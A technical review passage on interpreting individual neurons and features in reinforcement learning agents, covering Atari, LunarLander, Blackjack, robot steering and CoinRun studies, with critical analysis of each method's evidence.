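Pong depends on about five quantities, namely the ball's position and velocity and the position of the agent's paddle. Norton estimates about 20 for Breakout and more than 40 for Space Invaders, and proposes that the number of active neurons reflects the complexity of the task. In Pong, the number of active neurons did not grow in proportion to layer size. A layer of 32 neurons had 5 active ones, and two layers of 128 had 5 and 14.

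Norton suggests, without proof, that random convolutional layers provide only a few useful directions, and a neuron that learns none of them stops activating. In this explanation, convolutional layers that can change can create useful input for every neuron.

A Pong score runs from −21, when the agent loses every point, to +21. Removing the active neurons always lowered the score to −21, the level of random play, while removing all the others left it almost unchanged. For example, an agent with three active neurons scored 15.2 normally and 14.8 without the other 61.

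The fall to −21 is less informative than it looks, because without its active neurons the layer sends almost nothing forward and the agent gets almost no information from the screen. In the trained networks, nearly all 64 neurons are active, so removing them shuts down the whole layer. The finding that the frozen agents didn't need their inactive neurons is more useful.

Norton also removed neurons one at a time from another Pong agent with three active neurons. One of them, neuron 54, hardly distinguished between up, down and stay, yet removing it cut the score from 19.4 to 7.4. Norton concludes that it encodes the value estimate. But a PPO agent does not use its value estimate to choose actions after training, so the neuron must have affected the actions in some other way. A second neuron correlated with the value estimate about as strongly (0.51, against 0.52 for neuron 54). Neuron 54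 may affect the actions only in combination with the other two, which testing one neuron at a time would not show.

The counts need some caution. The Space Invaders figure comes from two agents, both with 42 active neurons, and the complexity estimates are Norton's own. The Pong agents with only one or two active neurons lost on average, scoring between −0.9 and −11.5, but three neurons were enough to win. Among three Pong agents trained the same way, the one with 5 active neurons scored 14.1, and those with 7 and 11 scored 18.4 and 18.7. Many other frozen agents never learned to play, so these counts describe only the random networks that happened to work.

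In a fourth game, Freeway, the number of active neurons can be misleading. An agent that always presses "up", whatever is on the screen, gets about 65 per cent of the best score. One frozen agent had no active neurons in this layer and still scored 21.1, because the constants in its later layers were enough to select "up". Another had four active neurons, and removing all of them made almost no difference.

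Norton's counts are not directly comparable with those of Sokar and colleagues because the two studies use different measures of activity, training algorithms and layer sizes. Neuron C in the earlier example has a mean activation of 0.02, so it is active by Norton's fixed cut-off of 0.01 but dormant by a relative score with a threshold of 0.025. Sokar and colleagues found growing numbers of dormant neurons in DQN agents, which therefore does not contradict Norton's finding that fully trained PPO agents used nearly all of theirs.

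Many active neurons may also carry much the same information. To measure this, Norton uses the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is the amount of variation in the activations along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If four directions vary equally, the ratio is 4² / 4 = 4. If all the variation lies along one direction, it is 1, however many neurons take part.

Norton computed the ratio for the second dense layer of Breakout agents, in a version of the game that repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. The agent with trained convolutional layers had 51 active neurons in its first dense layer but a ratio of only 3.6, while the frozen agents averaged between 10 and 14. Without the repeated actions, the trained agent's ratio rose to 8.9, close to the average of 9.5 for the frozen agents.

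## How are neurons explained in agents that do not see images?

Many agents receive a short list of numbers instead of an image. In LunarLander, a game in which a small craft has to land on a pad, the eight numbers give the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its speed in each direction, its angle, its rate of turning, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. Neurons in these agents are harder to label, even though the inputs are easier to read than pixels. *Network Dissection* could compare a unit with outlines of trees because people already had the concept "tree" and had drawn the outlines. A height of 0.43 doesn't correspond to a ready-made concept in the same way, because there is no agreed cutoff for "low".

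### Turning numbers into concepts

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make concepts by dividing each state variable into intervals. A concept such as "the height is between a and b" is either true or false in any state, so they can match it to a neuron much as one matches "tree" to a unit in an image classifier. In an earlier version of the paper, they chose the intervals by hand, with six for horizontal position and seven for height. In the latest version, they place the boundaries where the agent's value estimate changes most.

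The standard measure for choosing such a cut is variance reduction:

reduction = Var(V) − (n₁/n) Var(V₁) − (n₂/n) Var(V₂).

Here V is the list of value estimates for n sampled states, and the cut divides them into groups of n₁ and n₂ states with value estimates V₁ and V₂. Suppose four states have heights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0 and value estimates of 100, 90, 20 and 10. The variance of all four estimates is 1,625. A cut between 0.2 and 0.9 leaves a variance of 25 in each group, a reduction of 1,600. A cut between 0.1 and 0.2 reduces the variance by only 675, so the program would choose the first cut and treat heights of 0.1 and 0.2 as the same concept.

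These intervals reflect differences that affect the agent's value estimate, but they can miss differences that affect only its actions. A craft slightly left of the pad and one equally far to the right may have the same value, although they need opposite corrections. If values are symmetric in this way, a cut at the centre does not reduce the variance.

Jiang and colleagues then sample 10,000 states and record which neurons in the second hidden layer are active (activation above zero) in each. They skip neurons that are active in 5 per cent of states or fewer. For each remaining neuron, a beam search combines up to five concepts with AND, OR and NOT. It scores how well each formula matches the neuron using Jaccard similarity, which is IoU counted over states instead of pixels.

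In a DQN agent for LunarLander, neuron 19 matches "both legs on the ground" with a similarity of 0.984. The earlier version of the paper gives neuron 19's formula as "left leg or right leg on the ground". The two formulas differ only when exactly one leg is touching the ground, which probably happens in few of the sampled states, so a high score may not show which formula is right. Neuron 41 has a similarity of 0.999 with its formula. The height interval Y4 starts at 1.37 in the paper's table but at 0.91 in its text, so formulas that contain Y4 are hard to interpret.

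The latest version of the paper highlights neurons 19, 41 and 9, and none of their formulas contains vertical speed. Yet *ReShap* (2026), which divides an agent's output among its inputs, found vertical speed to be the most influential input in LunarLander agents trained with three different algorithms. These results are compatible because the three neurons are a small part of a layer of 64. The earlier version of the paper that highlights them also lists two neurons, 18 and 30, that follow the speed of descent.

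### What is a similarity of 0.999 worth?

Neuron 41's formula includes a range of horizontal speeds that contains zero, and the formula is true in nearly any state where the craft is airborne. If the craft is airborne in most of the sampled states and the neuron is active in most of them, the formula and the neuron's activity will overlap heavily even if they are unrelated.

If a neuron is active in 99 per cent of states and an unrelated formula is true in 99 per cent, both hold in about 98 per cent of states and at least one holds in 99.99 per cent, so their similarity is 0.98. If both figures were 5 per cent, the similarity would be 0.03. Jiang and colleagues exclude neurons that are rarely active but not those that are nearly always active, and they do not report how often each neuron is active. Neuron 41's similarity of 0.999 is an excellent match if the neuron is active in half of the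 states, but if it is active in 99.9 per cent, any formula that is always true would score the same.

For Blackjack, one can estimate the missing baseline. The agent sees the sum of its cards, the dealer's visible card, and whether it holds an ace that can count as 11. A neuron active in every hand would get a similarity equal to the share of hands in which the formula is true. The last column gives that share for newly dealt two-card hands from an endless deck. The sampled states also include hands from later in the game, so the true baselines will differ somewhat.

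| Neuron | Formula | Similarity | Baseline for a neuron that is always active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Player's sum is 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 13 | Player's sum is 6 to 10 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 6 | Player's sum is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Neurons 28, 13 and 17 match their formulas far better than the baseline. Neuron 6 has the same similarity score as neuron 17, but a neuron that was active in every hand would score almost as high. Neuron 6 may switch off at 9, 10 and 11, but its score is hardly evidence that it does.

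Longer formulas can also inflate the similarity, as they can in image classifiers. This is less of a concern for neuron 28 because its five terms are neighbouring sums that a Blackjack player would group anyway.

Jiang and colleagues also found that neurons in wider networks match concepts less well. This suggests that having too few neurons in a layer is not the only reason they become polysemantic, because if it were, extra width should make them easier to label. A wide layer may divide the states among many neurons in ways that no short formula describes.

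### Moving the lander

To test their labels, Jiang and colleagues changed a state so that a neuron's formula became false, then checked how the neuron's activation and the agent's action changed. Neuron 5 in the LunarLander agent has a five-term formula that is mainly about position and angle. When the craft was at a horizontal position of 0.27, the neuron's activation was 4.00 and the agent fired its left engine. When they moved the craft to −0.24 and left the other inputs unchanged, the activation fell to −4.48 and the agent fired its main engine instead.

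The drop in activation supports the label, but only for one pair of states. We can learn little about neuron 5 from the change of action, because every neuron receives the new position and any of them could have changed the action. A better test would be to leave the craft at 0.27, change only neuron 5, to its value at −0.24, and see whether the agent still fires its left engine.

The Blackjack tests have the same weakness. When Jiang and colleagues changed the player's sum from 20 to 14, neuron 28 switched off and the agent took another card instead of sticking. Any competent player would do the same, with or without such a neuron, so the result doesn't show that neuron 28 affected the agent's choice.

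The connection weights are more informative. When the sum is 20, neuron 28 has an activation of 2.044, and its weights are 0.371 for "stick" and 0.157 for "hit". It therefore adds 0.76 to the estimated value of sticking and 0.32 to that of hitting, which favours sticking by 0.44. Whether this difference decides the action depends on the gap between the two actions' total values.

### A decision tree for each neuron

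Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, train a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the state, so they fit the cuts to the neuron instead of to the value estimate. The tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the angle is below 0.2, and each path through it describes a situation and predicts an activation. This method keeps the strength of the activation, which a yes-or-no match discards.

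One of Wang and colleagues' agents controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Neuron 7 followed the phases of the runner's stride, and the neuron's tree separated time on the ground from time in the air using the position of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin. Neuron 3 peaked when a foot came down too early and the runner was about to trip or flip over. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such neurons to detect failures.

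These neurons come from a neural circuit policy, a compact design that had the simplest trees of the six designs compared on this task. Its neurons needed 3.9 routes on average, against 5.7 in an ordinary fully connected network.

The trees use the state at one moment at a time, and people choose the state variables. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these variables may not capture what the agent has learned. For example, an agent may act on its own estimate of something it cannot observe. In *SleepWalking* (2026), linear probes on the hidden layers of a four-legged robot without vision decoded reconstructed terrain features better than the true ones. A tree built only from the true terrain features could fail to explain a neuron that tracks the estimate.

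### Steering a robot through its neurons

In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), Li, Peng and colleagues looked for neurons that control a movement, such as turning or speeding up. Neuroscientists had found that electrically stimulating different places in a monkey's motor cortex produces different movements. Li and colleagues wanted a similar map from neurons to movements for trained agents.

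They run the agent for five episodes, recording every neuron's activation and quantities such as speed and rate of turning. They cut each recording into overlapping windows of 64 time steps and compute how strongly it varies at each frequency, which gives a spectrogram. For each movement s, they choose the neuron z with the smallest average difference

D(z, s) = ‖SG(z) − SG(s)‖,

where SG is the spectrogram. Comparing frequencies allows for delays. If a neuron rises and falls at the same rate as a leg but a quarter of a cycle earlier, their ordinary correlation is zero, while their spectrograms can match. However, some neuron always has the smallest difference, even if none has anything to do with the movement.

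Li and colleagues test an explanation by replacing the neuron's output with a constant v = cρ, where ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π and p is the average phase difference between the neuron and the movement. ρ is 1 when the neuron and the movement rise together, and −1 when one rises as the other falls. They usually find the strength c by trying values and watching the agent. To make the two-legged robot Cassie do a backflip, they activated the neurons matched to height, pitch and knee force, although its training had rewarded only moving forward.

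The formula for ρ is questionable. Li and colleagues assume that the neuron sets how fast the movement changes. In a steady oscillation, the rate of change runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of the movement, so the formula gives ρ = 0 and no push. Because they adjust the strength by trial and error, the method may work even where the formula is unreliable.

An experiment in a driving simulator measured the benefit. The agents had trained in light traffic, but the 20 test maps had three times as many cars, along with traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five people helped a PPO agent, either by taking over the steering and throttle or by pressing keys that activated its neurons.

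| Driver | Success rate | Collisions per episode | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.75 | 3.37 | none |
| Agent, with a person taking the controls | 0.92 | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| Agent, with a person activating neurons | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Person alone | 0.95 | 0.47 | 405.6 |

Much of the improvement over the agent alone comes from the person's judgement, so it is more useful to compare the two kinds of help. Activating neurons worked at least as well as taking the controls, which is good evidence that the chosen neurons affect the car's movement in a predictable way. The number of steps was lower partly because one key press keeps a neuron active for a while. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons would show how much the frequency matching contributes.

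In another test, a four-legged robot that could not sense its surroundings had to cross ground scattered with obstacles. It covered a distance of 6.6 on its own and 16.9 when people steered it through its neurons. A robot trained on that course with vision covered 18.6. Li and colleagues tested only agents that receive a list of numbers and choose continuous actions, and they give no guarantee of safety.

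Later work automates the steering. *Latent Activation Editing* (2025) changes hidden activations in a trained controller for small four-rotor aircraft to reduce collisions. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), Das, Chiu and colleagues split 30 activations from a controller of this kind into sparse autoencoder features. They select the features that correlate with a behaviour, then train a small second network to rescale and shift them at every step.

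When the aircraft had to follow a set speed, the average error fell from 0.322 to 0.085 metres per second. A fixed push along one feature lowered it only to 0.305, so the right change seems to depend on the situation, which a person pressing keys can judge. When the task was to fly in a square formation, the error rose from 0.280 to 0.797 if the small network edited all 30 activations directly, but fell to 0.086 if it edited selected features.

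However, successful steering does not show what the features mean. Das and colleagues also taught the aircraft to avoid surveillance cameras, which the original controller had never encountered and does not directly represent. The small network received information about the cameras and used features related to movement to steer the aircraft around them, reducing its exposure to the cameras by about two thirds.

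### Which neurons are active together?

*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) compares how neurons activate together in different situations. It uses a model checker, a program that can examine every state a system can reach and calculate the exact probability of an event. The main agent is a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. The model checker follows only the actions the trained agent would take and collects the states involved in a chosen requirement.

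For each set of states, Gross and Spieker compute the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons. The result is a graph with neurons as points and correlations as the weights of the links. They rank the neurons with PageRank, an algorithm developed for web pages:

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ PR(j)/D(j).

Here N is the number of neurons, Wᵢⱼ is the correlation between neurons i and j, D(j) is the sum of neuron j's link weights, and d is usually 0.85. A neuron ranks high if its activation correlates with the activations of other high-ranking neurons.

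The top neuron for completing one job was in the first hidden layer, and the top neuron for completing two was in the third. A separate algorithm divided the neurons into strongly linked communities, which overlapped by about 97 per cent between the two cases. Gross and Spieker also divided the two-job states into 22 critical ones, where the agent's value estimates for its best and worst actions differed by at least 100, and 184 others. The communities for these two sets of states overlapped by about 93 per cent. So the agent seems to use much the same groups of neurons throughout, while the ranking of neurons within those groups changes.

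The changes in ranking may be partly noise, because the one-job set has only 12 states. With so few, about one in twenty pairs of unrelated neurons would correlate more strongly than ±0.58 by chance. Consecutive states in a taxi ride are also similar, which makes chance correlations more likely.

A neuron can also rank high without the agent depending on it, because redundant neurons correlate strongly with one another, which raises their rank.

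Gross and Spieker checked the ranking by disconnecting the highest-ranked inputs. When they disconnected the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs, the probability of completing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, as one would expect if the taxi had to guess among four destinations. Disconnecting the inputs ranked highest for completing one job, which included fuel and one coordinate of the destination, reduced the probability of completing it to zero. But the first passenger always has the same destination, so the agent gets almost no information from that coordinate during the first job. Disconnecting it may lower performance only because the next layer then receives an unfamiliar input. The test also covered only inputs, so it doesn't show whether the high-ranking hidden neurons matter.

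### Guessing a hidden rule

An agent may also need to work out something that none of its inputs states. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a transformer that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. It sees a list of objects with their shapes, colours and positions, and has to put each object in one of four buckets. The game accepts or rejects each move according to a rule that the agent never sees. There were two possible rules, and they assigned every shape to different buckets:

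| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent can tell which rule applies from the result of its first move. In the examples that Tan and colleagues show, it first tried a triangle in bucket 2. If the game accepted the move, the agent continued with rule 2, and if not, it switched to rule 1. Its weights were fixed during play, so it must have used the record of earlier moves in its input.

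Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activations from the moments when it chose a move. One feature was active when the agent put a circle in bucket 1 at the start of a game. This move succeeded about half the time, which is consistent with a first guess at the rule. Another feature was active when the agent put squares in bucket 2, which was consistently correct.

They also measured how well groups of features identify the chosen shape or bucket. Each feature in a group had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time when active. At least one feature in a bucket's group was active on every decision that used that bucket, but the agent had chosen that bucket in only 51 per cent of the decisions where any feature in the group was active. If the agent used the four buckets equally often, each group was active on about half of all decisions. For shapes, the groups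 covered 79 per cent of the relevant decisions and were right 72 per cent of the time.

Some of this match comes from the autoencoder's training loss, which included a term for predicting the agent's action scores and so encouraged features that follow the chosen action. Also, the reported scores cover only shapes and buckets, not the rule itself. A feature for rule 1 would be active once the agent had settled on that rule, whichever shape it moved next. Tan and colleagues did not change any features during play, so we don't know whether turning on a "rule 1" feature after a successful guess at rule 2 would make the agent switch.

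## Can hidden features explain an agent's mistakes?

When an agent fails, it may have missed something on the screen, or detected it and acted badly anyway. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to determine which happened in a game-playing agent. It uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps from left to right to collect a coin at the end of the level, avoiding stationary buzzsaws, enemies that move left and right, and chasms with lava at the bottom. The game generates each level at random, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

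The agent's input is a single colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, with its own character always in the centre. The agent has no memory and receives no earlier frames, so the game draws two grey squares in the top left corner whose shades show the character's horizontal and vertical speed. The network has five convolutional layers, the first with 16 channels and the others with 32, followed by dense layers. It outputs a value estimate and probabilities for nine actions. Hilton and colleagues trained it with PPO for about 2 billion time steps.

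The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin. If the bonus counts as 1, the value estimate is the probability of finishing the level, discounted by 0.999 per step. An agent certain to reach the coin in 51 steps has a value of 0.999⁵¹, or 0.95. A value of 0.95 can therefore mean either that the agent has a safe run of moderate length ahead, or that the coin is close but the agent has a 5 per cent risk of dying first.

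The researchers also simplified an existing network design to make it easier to interpret. They cut its convolutional layers from 12 to 5 and removed the connections that let information skip layers, with no noticeable loss of performance. In the shallower network, the features that detect objects were concentrated in the third layer instead of spread over several. If the filters move one pixel at a time, an activation in this layer depends on a 24-by-24-pixel patch, which is large enough to contain a buzzsaw.

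### From channels to good and bad news

To find out what the third layer detects, Hilton and colleagues sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's play and used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the layer's channels to fewer features. They then looked at the patches that activated each feature most and labelled it by hand. Of 16 features, some had simple labels such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "left edge of box". Others were less clear. The feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" is often active during play on platforms with no buzzsaw nearby, although the patches that activated it most all contain one.

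A feature can also respond to different things in different parts of the image. The coin feature responds strongly to coins, but also to the speed square in the top left corner when the character is running right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so later layers can distinguish the two by where the activation occurs. An ordinary set of top examples could fail to show this, so the researchers also found the strongest example for each position.

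The labels describe what the features respond to. To measure how much each feature matters to the value estimate, Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method of attribution:

attribution(x) = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα.

Here A(x) is the list of the layer's activations for frame x, F is the rest of the network up to the value estimate, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The integral averages the gradient as all the activations grow together from zero to their actual values. The program approximates this average using ten points along the way.

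The simple measure of contribution described earlier, activation times gradient, can miss a feature's effect. Suppose a coin channel adds 0.1 to the value per unit of activation, up to an activation of 1, and nothing beyond that. In a frame where its activation is 2, the gradient is zero, so the measured contribution is zero too. Averaging the gradient from 0 to 2 avoids this. The gradient is 0.1 for the first half of that range and zero for the second, so the average is 0.05. Multiplying this by the activation of 2 gives 0.1, the amount the channel added.

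The attributions for a frame add up to V(x) − F(0), the difference between the value estimate and what the network would output if every activation in the layer were zero. Hilton and colleagues describe positive attributions as "good news" and negative ones as "bad news". They overlay the attributions on the frame, with one colour for each feature.

For this display, they got the features by factorising the attributions instead of the activations. This favours channels that affect the value estimate over channels that are merely active. The method accepts only non-negative numbers, so they separated the positive and negative parts of the attributions and stacked them. Whether they factorised attributions or activations, most features were nearly identical to single channels, so a neuron was usually a reasonable unit of explanation in this layer.

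But the sign of an attribution can be misleading. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the end of the level should raise the value by 2 per cent, the network could add 1 per cent for each, or add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall. Both give the right total, but in the second case the wall gets a negative attribution even though it appears where the value should rise. Hilton and colleagues suspect that such correlations explain why, in one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it.

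### Lost levels and false alarms

The agent failed about 1 level in 200. Hilton and colleagues went through several of these failures step by step and could usually tell what had happened. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the character was in the air. The agent steered too far to the right, and the buzzsaw came back into view too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the platform the character was about to land on moved below the bottom of the screen, and the agent did not move far enough to reach it. In a third, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy.

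The first two failures come from the agent's lack of memory. Its features may have detected everything visible, but the important object was out of view at that moment. Bad luck often contributed too, because the agent samples its actions from its probabilities and sometimes draws a poor one. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers picked the examples by hand. They could have tested the first explanation by putting the hidden buzzsaw back into the frame and checking whether the agent chose a different action.

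They also searched for errors in the value estimate itself, using a quantity that PPO computes during training. For a step without a reward, its main ingredient is

δ = γV(next frame) − V(this frame),

where γ is the discount factor. If the value rises from 0.95 to 0.98, δ is 0.999 × 0.98 − 0.95, or about 0.03. When the value estimates are accurate, δ averages out to zero, so an unusually large value means that something unexpected happened or that one of the estimates was wrong.

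The search found two frames in which a feature responded to something that was not there, which the researchers call hallucinations. In one, the value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single time step when the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall. In the other, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent for one step when the buzzsaw feature responded to the character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but the crouching character accounted for more of the drop.

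These responses can reasonably be called mistakes, because the value estimate has a known task and the responses made it less accurate. But they were too brief to affect the agent's play.

The attributions are also less reliable in frames like these. In the buzzsaw frame, most features had large positive and negative attributions at once, and a significant part of the total did not belong to any of the labelled features. The researchers have no good explanation for this. A more direct test would be to remove the buzzsaw feature at the character's position in that frame only and see whether the estimate returns to about 94 per cent.

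### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

For a quantitative test, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer use a chosen feature. If v is the feature's direction in the space of channels, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation that lies along v. With two channels and v = (0, 1), the activations (3, 4) become (3, 0). The researchers built P into the weights of the fourth convolutional layer, so the edit is permanent and applies at every position. Because the features were close to single channels, this is nearly the same as disconnecting one channel from the next layer.

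The researchers made one version of the agent without the buzzsaw feature and another without the feature for enemies moving left. Each version played 10,000 levels. The original agent also played the game with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels lost to each cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
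| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

This is strong evidence that the two labels are right and that the agent uses both features to choose its actions. Hilton and colleagues had predicted which hazard each edited agent would run into. Each edit also serves as a control for the other. If removing any important channel made the agent clumsy, buzzsaw deaths would have risen in both edited agents, but they stayed at 0.36 per cent in the agent without the enemy feature.

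Removing the feature only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. It raised buzzsaw deaths by 12.4 percentage points, which is 39 per cent of the 31.8-point rise caused by making the buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the edit with further directions could not bring this share above about 50 per cent without harming the agent's other abilities. The agent must therefore have other ways to detect buzzsaws, and the main buzzsaw feature is a correct but incomplete explanation of how it avoids them. The "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature might be another part of the explanation, though nobody seems to have tested this.

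The enemy edit also increased deaths from enemies moving right from 12 levels to 97, far more than chance would explain. Hilton and colleagues report no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but note that enemies can change direction. The agent could miss an enemy moving left that then turned around before the collision, and the death would count under "moving right". That probably explains some of the increase. The feature may also help the agent detect enemies moving right. Counting how many of the 97 enemies had recently turned would help settle this.

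### Why synthetic images failed

Hilton and colleagues used real frames to label the features because activation maximisation produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond the agent's first layer. They tried more and less jitter, a penalty on extreme colours, a different objective, and directions across several channels instead of single channels. They also retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork for the game's objects and with noise added to the images. None of these changes noticeably improved the results.

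Their explanation is that CoinRun requires very little vision. The game has only a few kinds of object, each drawn much the same way every time, so the network can recognise a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of pixels. This shortcut works on frames from the game, but the search starts from noise and passes through images unlike any frame, where the shortcut may respond to almost anything. The attributions fit this account, since in one frame ten combinations of position and feature made up more than 80 per cent of the total.

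Real frames avoid the problem because they contain only arrangements that occur in the game. But a buzzsaw's teeth, its colour and the platform it sits on usually appear together in those frames, so they cannot show which of the three a feature responds to.

The unfinished, undated draft *Saliency as causality* describes a way to get synthetic inputs that look more like the game. The researchers trained a recurrent network to simulate CoinRun, with a trained agent, its weights fixed, inside the simulation. They then searched for simulated sequences that strongly activated a chosen neuron in the agent's memory, which the agent in the 2020 study lacked. Directions across several neurons looked more meaningful than single neurons, most of which remained hard to interpret.

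Whenever the agent's activations moved in the buzzsaw direction, the researchers instead moved them in the direction for boxes, which are safe to land on. The agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often, although the draft gives no figures. The researchers had replaced the game's backgrounds with plain black to simplify the simulator's task, so the method could not have revealed the error in which a background shape activated the coin feature.

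### Does variety make features readable?

Only one of the five convolutional layers was easy to interpret. The earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorised combinations of colours, and the later ones confusing mixtures of objects. Hilton and colleagues noticed that the interpretable layer detects the positions of objects, which CoinRun randomises. The game's artwork and rules hardly vary.

This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which states that a network will usually develop readable features at some level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. They argue for the "only if" part on the grounds that a network trained on a few situations can memorise them, so it doesn't need features that work in new ones. They hold the "if" part less strictly. For example, variety that is unrelated to the task may not produce any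 features.

They tested the hypothesis by limiting the number of training levels, training two networks at each of seven limits. Two researchers then scored eight features in each network without being told how many levels it had trained on, so each row has four scores.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable, average | Range of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4 to 53% |
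| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6 to 23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10 to 21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24 to 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54 to 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75 to 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70 to 96% |

All the networks completed more than 99 per cent of the levels they had trained on, so the differences appear only on new ones. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly as the agent moved through a level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left. Its features responded to background objects unrelated to the danger ahead.

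The overall trend is clear, but the scores are noisy. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features readable and the other 8.75 per cent. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding was imperfect, since a smooth value graph reveals that a network trained on few levels. They also stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. They call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

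Another problem is that part of the link between readability and success on new levels may come from how the researchers defined readability. A feature scored well if it consistently responded to the same objects and its attributions made sense, and the researchers decided that background objects should not matter. But a network that has memorised 100 levels may use a particular background object to estimate the agent's distance from the coin. A feature that responds only to that object would be easy to describe but would score badly.

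Success on new levels and readability also do not always rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success rose by 11 points while readability did not improve. To separate the two, one could train networks on few levels, use other techniques to help them generalise, and see whether their features become readable.

The failed synthetic images also complicate the hypothesis, because they did not improve when randomly generated artwork made the game more visually varied. Hilton and colleagues suggest that variety may help only if the task requires the network to handle it. Training does little to make an agent learn more if it can still finish the level by relying on a few telltale pixels.

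No one seems to have directly repeated this experiment since. The closest evidence comes from agents' behaviour in CoinRun, where layouts vary but the coin is always at the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents trained this way often miss a coin placed elsewhere, and that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This supports the idea that the kind of variety matters, but the study did not measure whether the agents' features also became easier to read.

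### Newer ways to explain an agent's errors

Some later methods build the explanation into training. *Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Concept-PPO, illustrating it with a frame from CoinRun and testing it on Atari games. People first mark the important objects in a set of frames, and a separate network learns to imitate their markings. The agent then trains on its usual loss plus a penalty for differing from the markings. The agent divides each frame into patches, masks those it treats as irrelevant, and assigns concepts such as "player" or "enemy" to the rest.

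The agents scored about as well as ordinary PPO agents on Pong and better on the other five games. In a study with 30 people and three of the games, about 82 per cent on average agreed that the agent had given an important object the right concept. This shows that the explanations match what people expect, as the penalty encourages, but not that they would reveal an error. The crouching character that activated the buzzsaw feature was informative because nobody expected it. Ji and colleagues did not test whether a wrongly marked patch predicts a bad move.

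Other work describes situations or regions of the screen instead of objects. *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal), the published version of the clustering method described earlier, reports groups of states in Ninja, another game with random levels. These groups, such as "making small jumps" and "touching the mushroom", recur in different episodes. They can show what an agent was doing when it failed, but not which object it failed to detect. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compares five agents using heatmaps of the image regions that influence them, and measures how widely each agent's attention spreads. A heatmap over the crouching character would not have shown that the network had responded to it as if it were a buzzsaw.

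By late 2026, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to study failures in robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) records a model's activations over 500 attempts at tasks and rewrites them as 2,048 features, at most 64 of them active at a time. The aim is to find features associated with success or failure. Even if no feature were related to the outcome, a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would pick out about 100 by chance. A feature may also be active because the attempt has already gone wrong, for instance if the robot has dropped the object.

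*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tests whether a model uses a feature by steering, which means fixing the feature at a large value while the model runs. If the robot then fails in the expected way, the feature can cause that kind of failure. But it may have played no part in a failure that occurred without steering. To check, one could repeat the failed attempt from the same starting position with the feature held at zero and see whether the robot succeeds.

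## Do an agent's channels show which goal it pursues?

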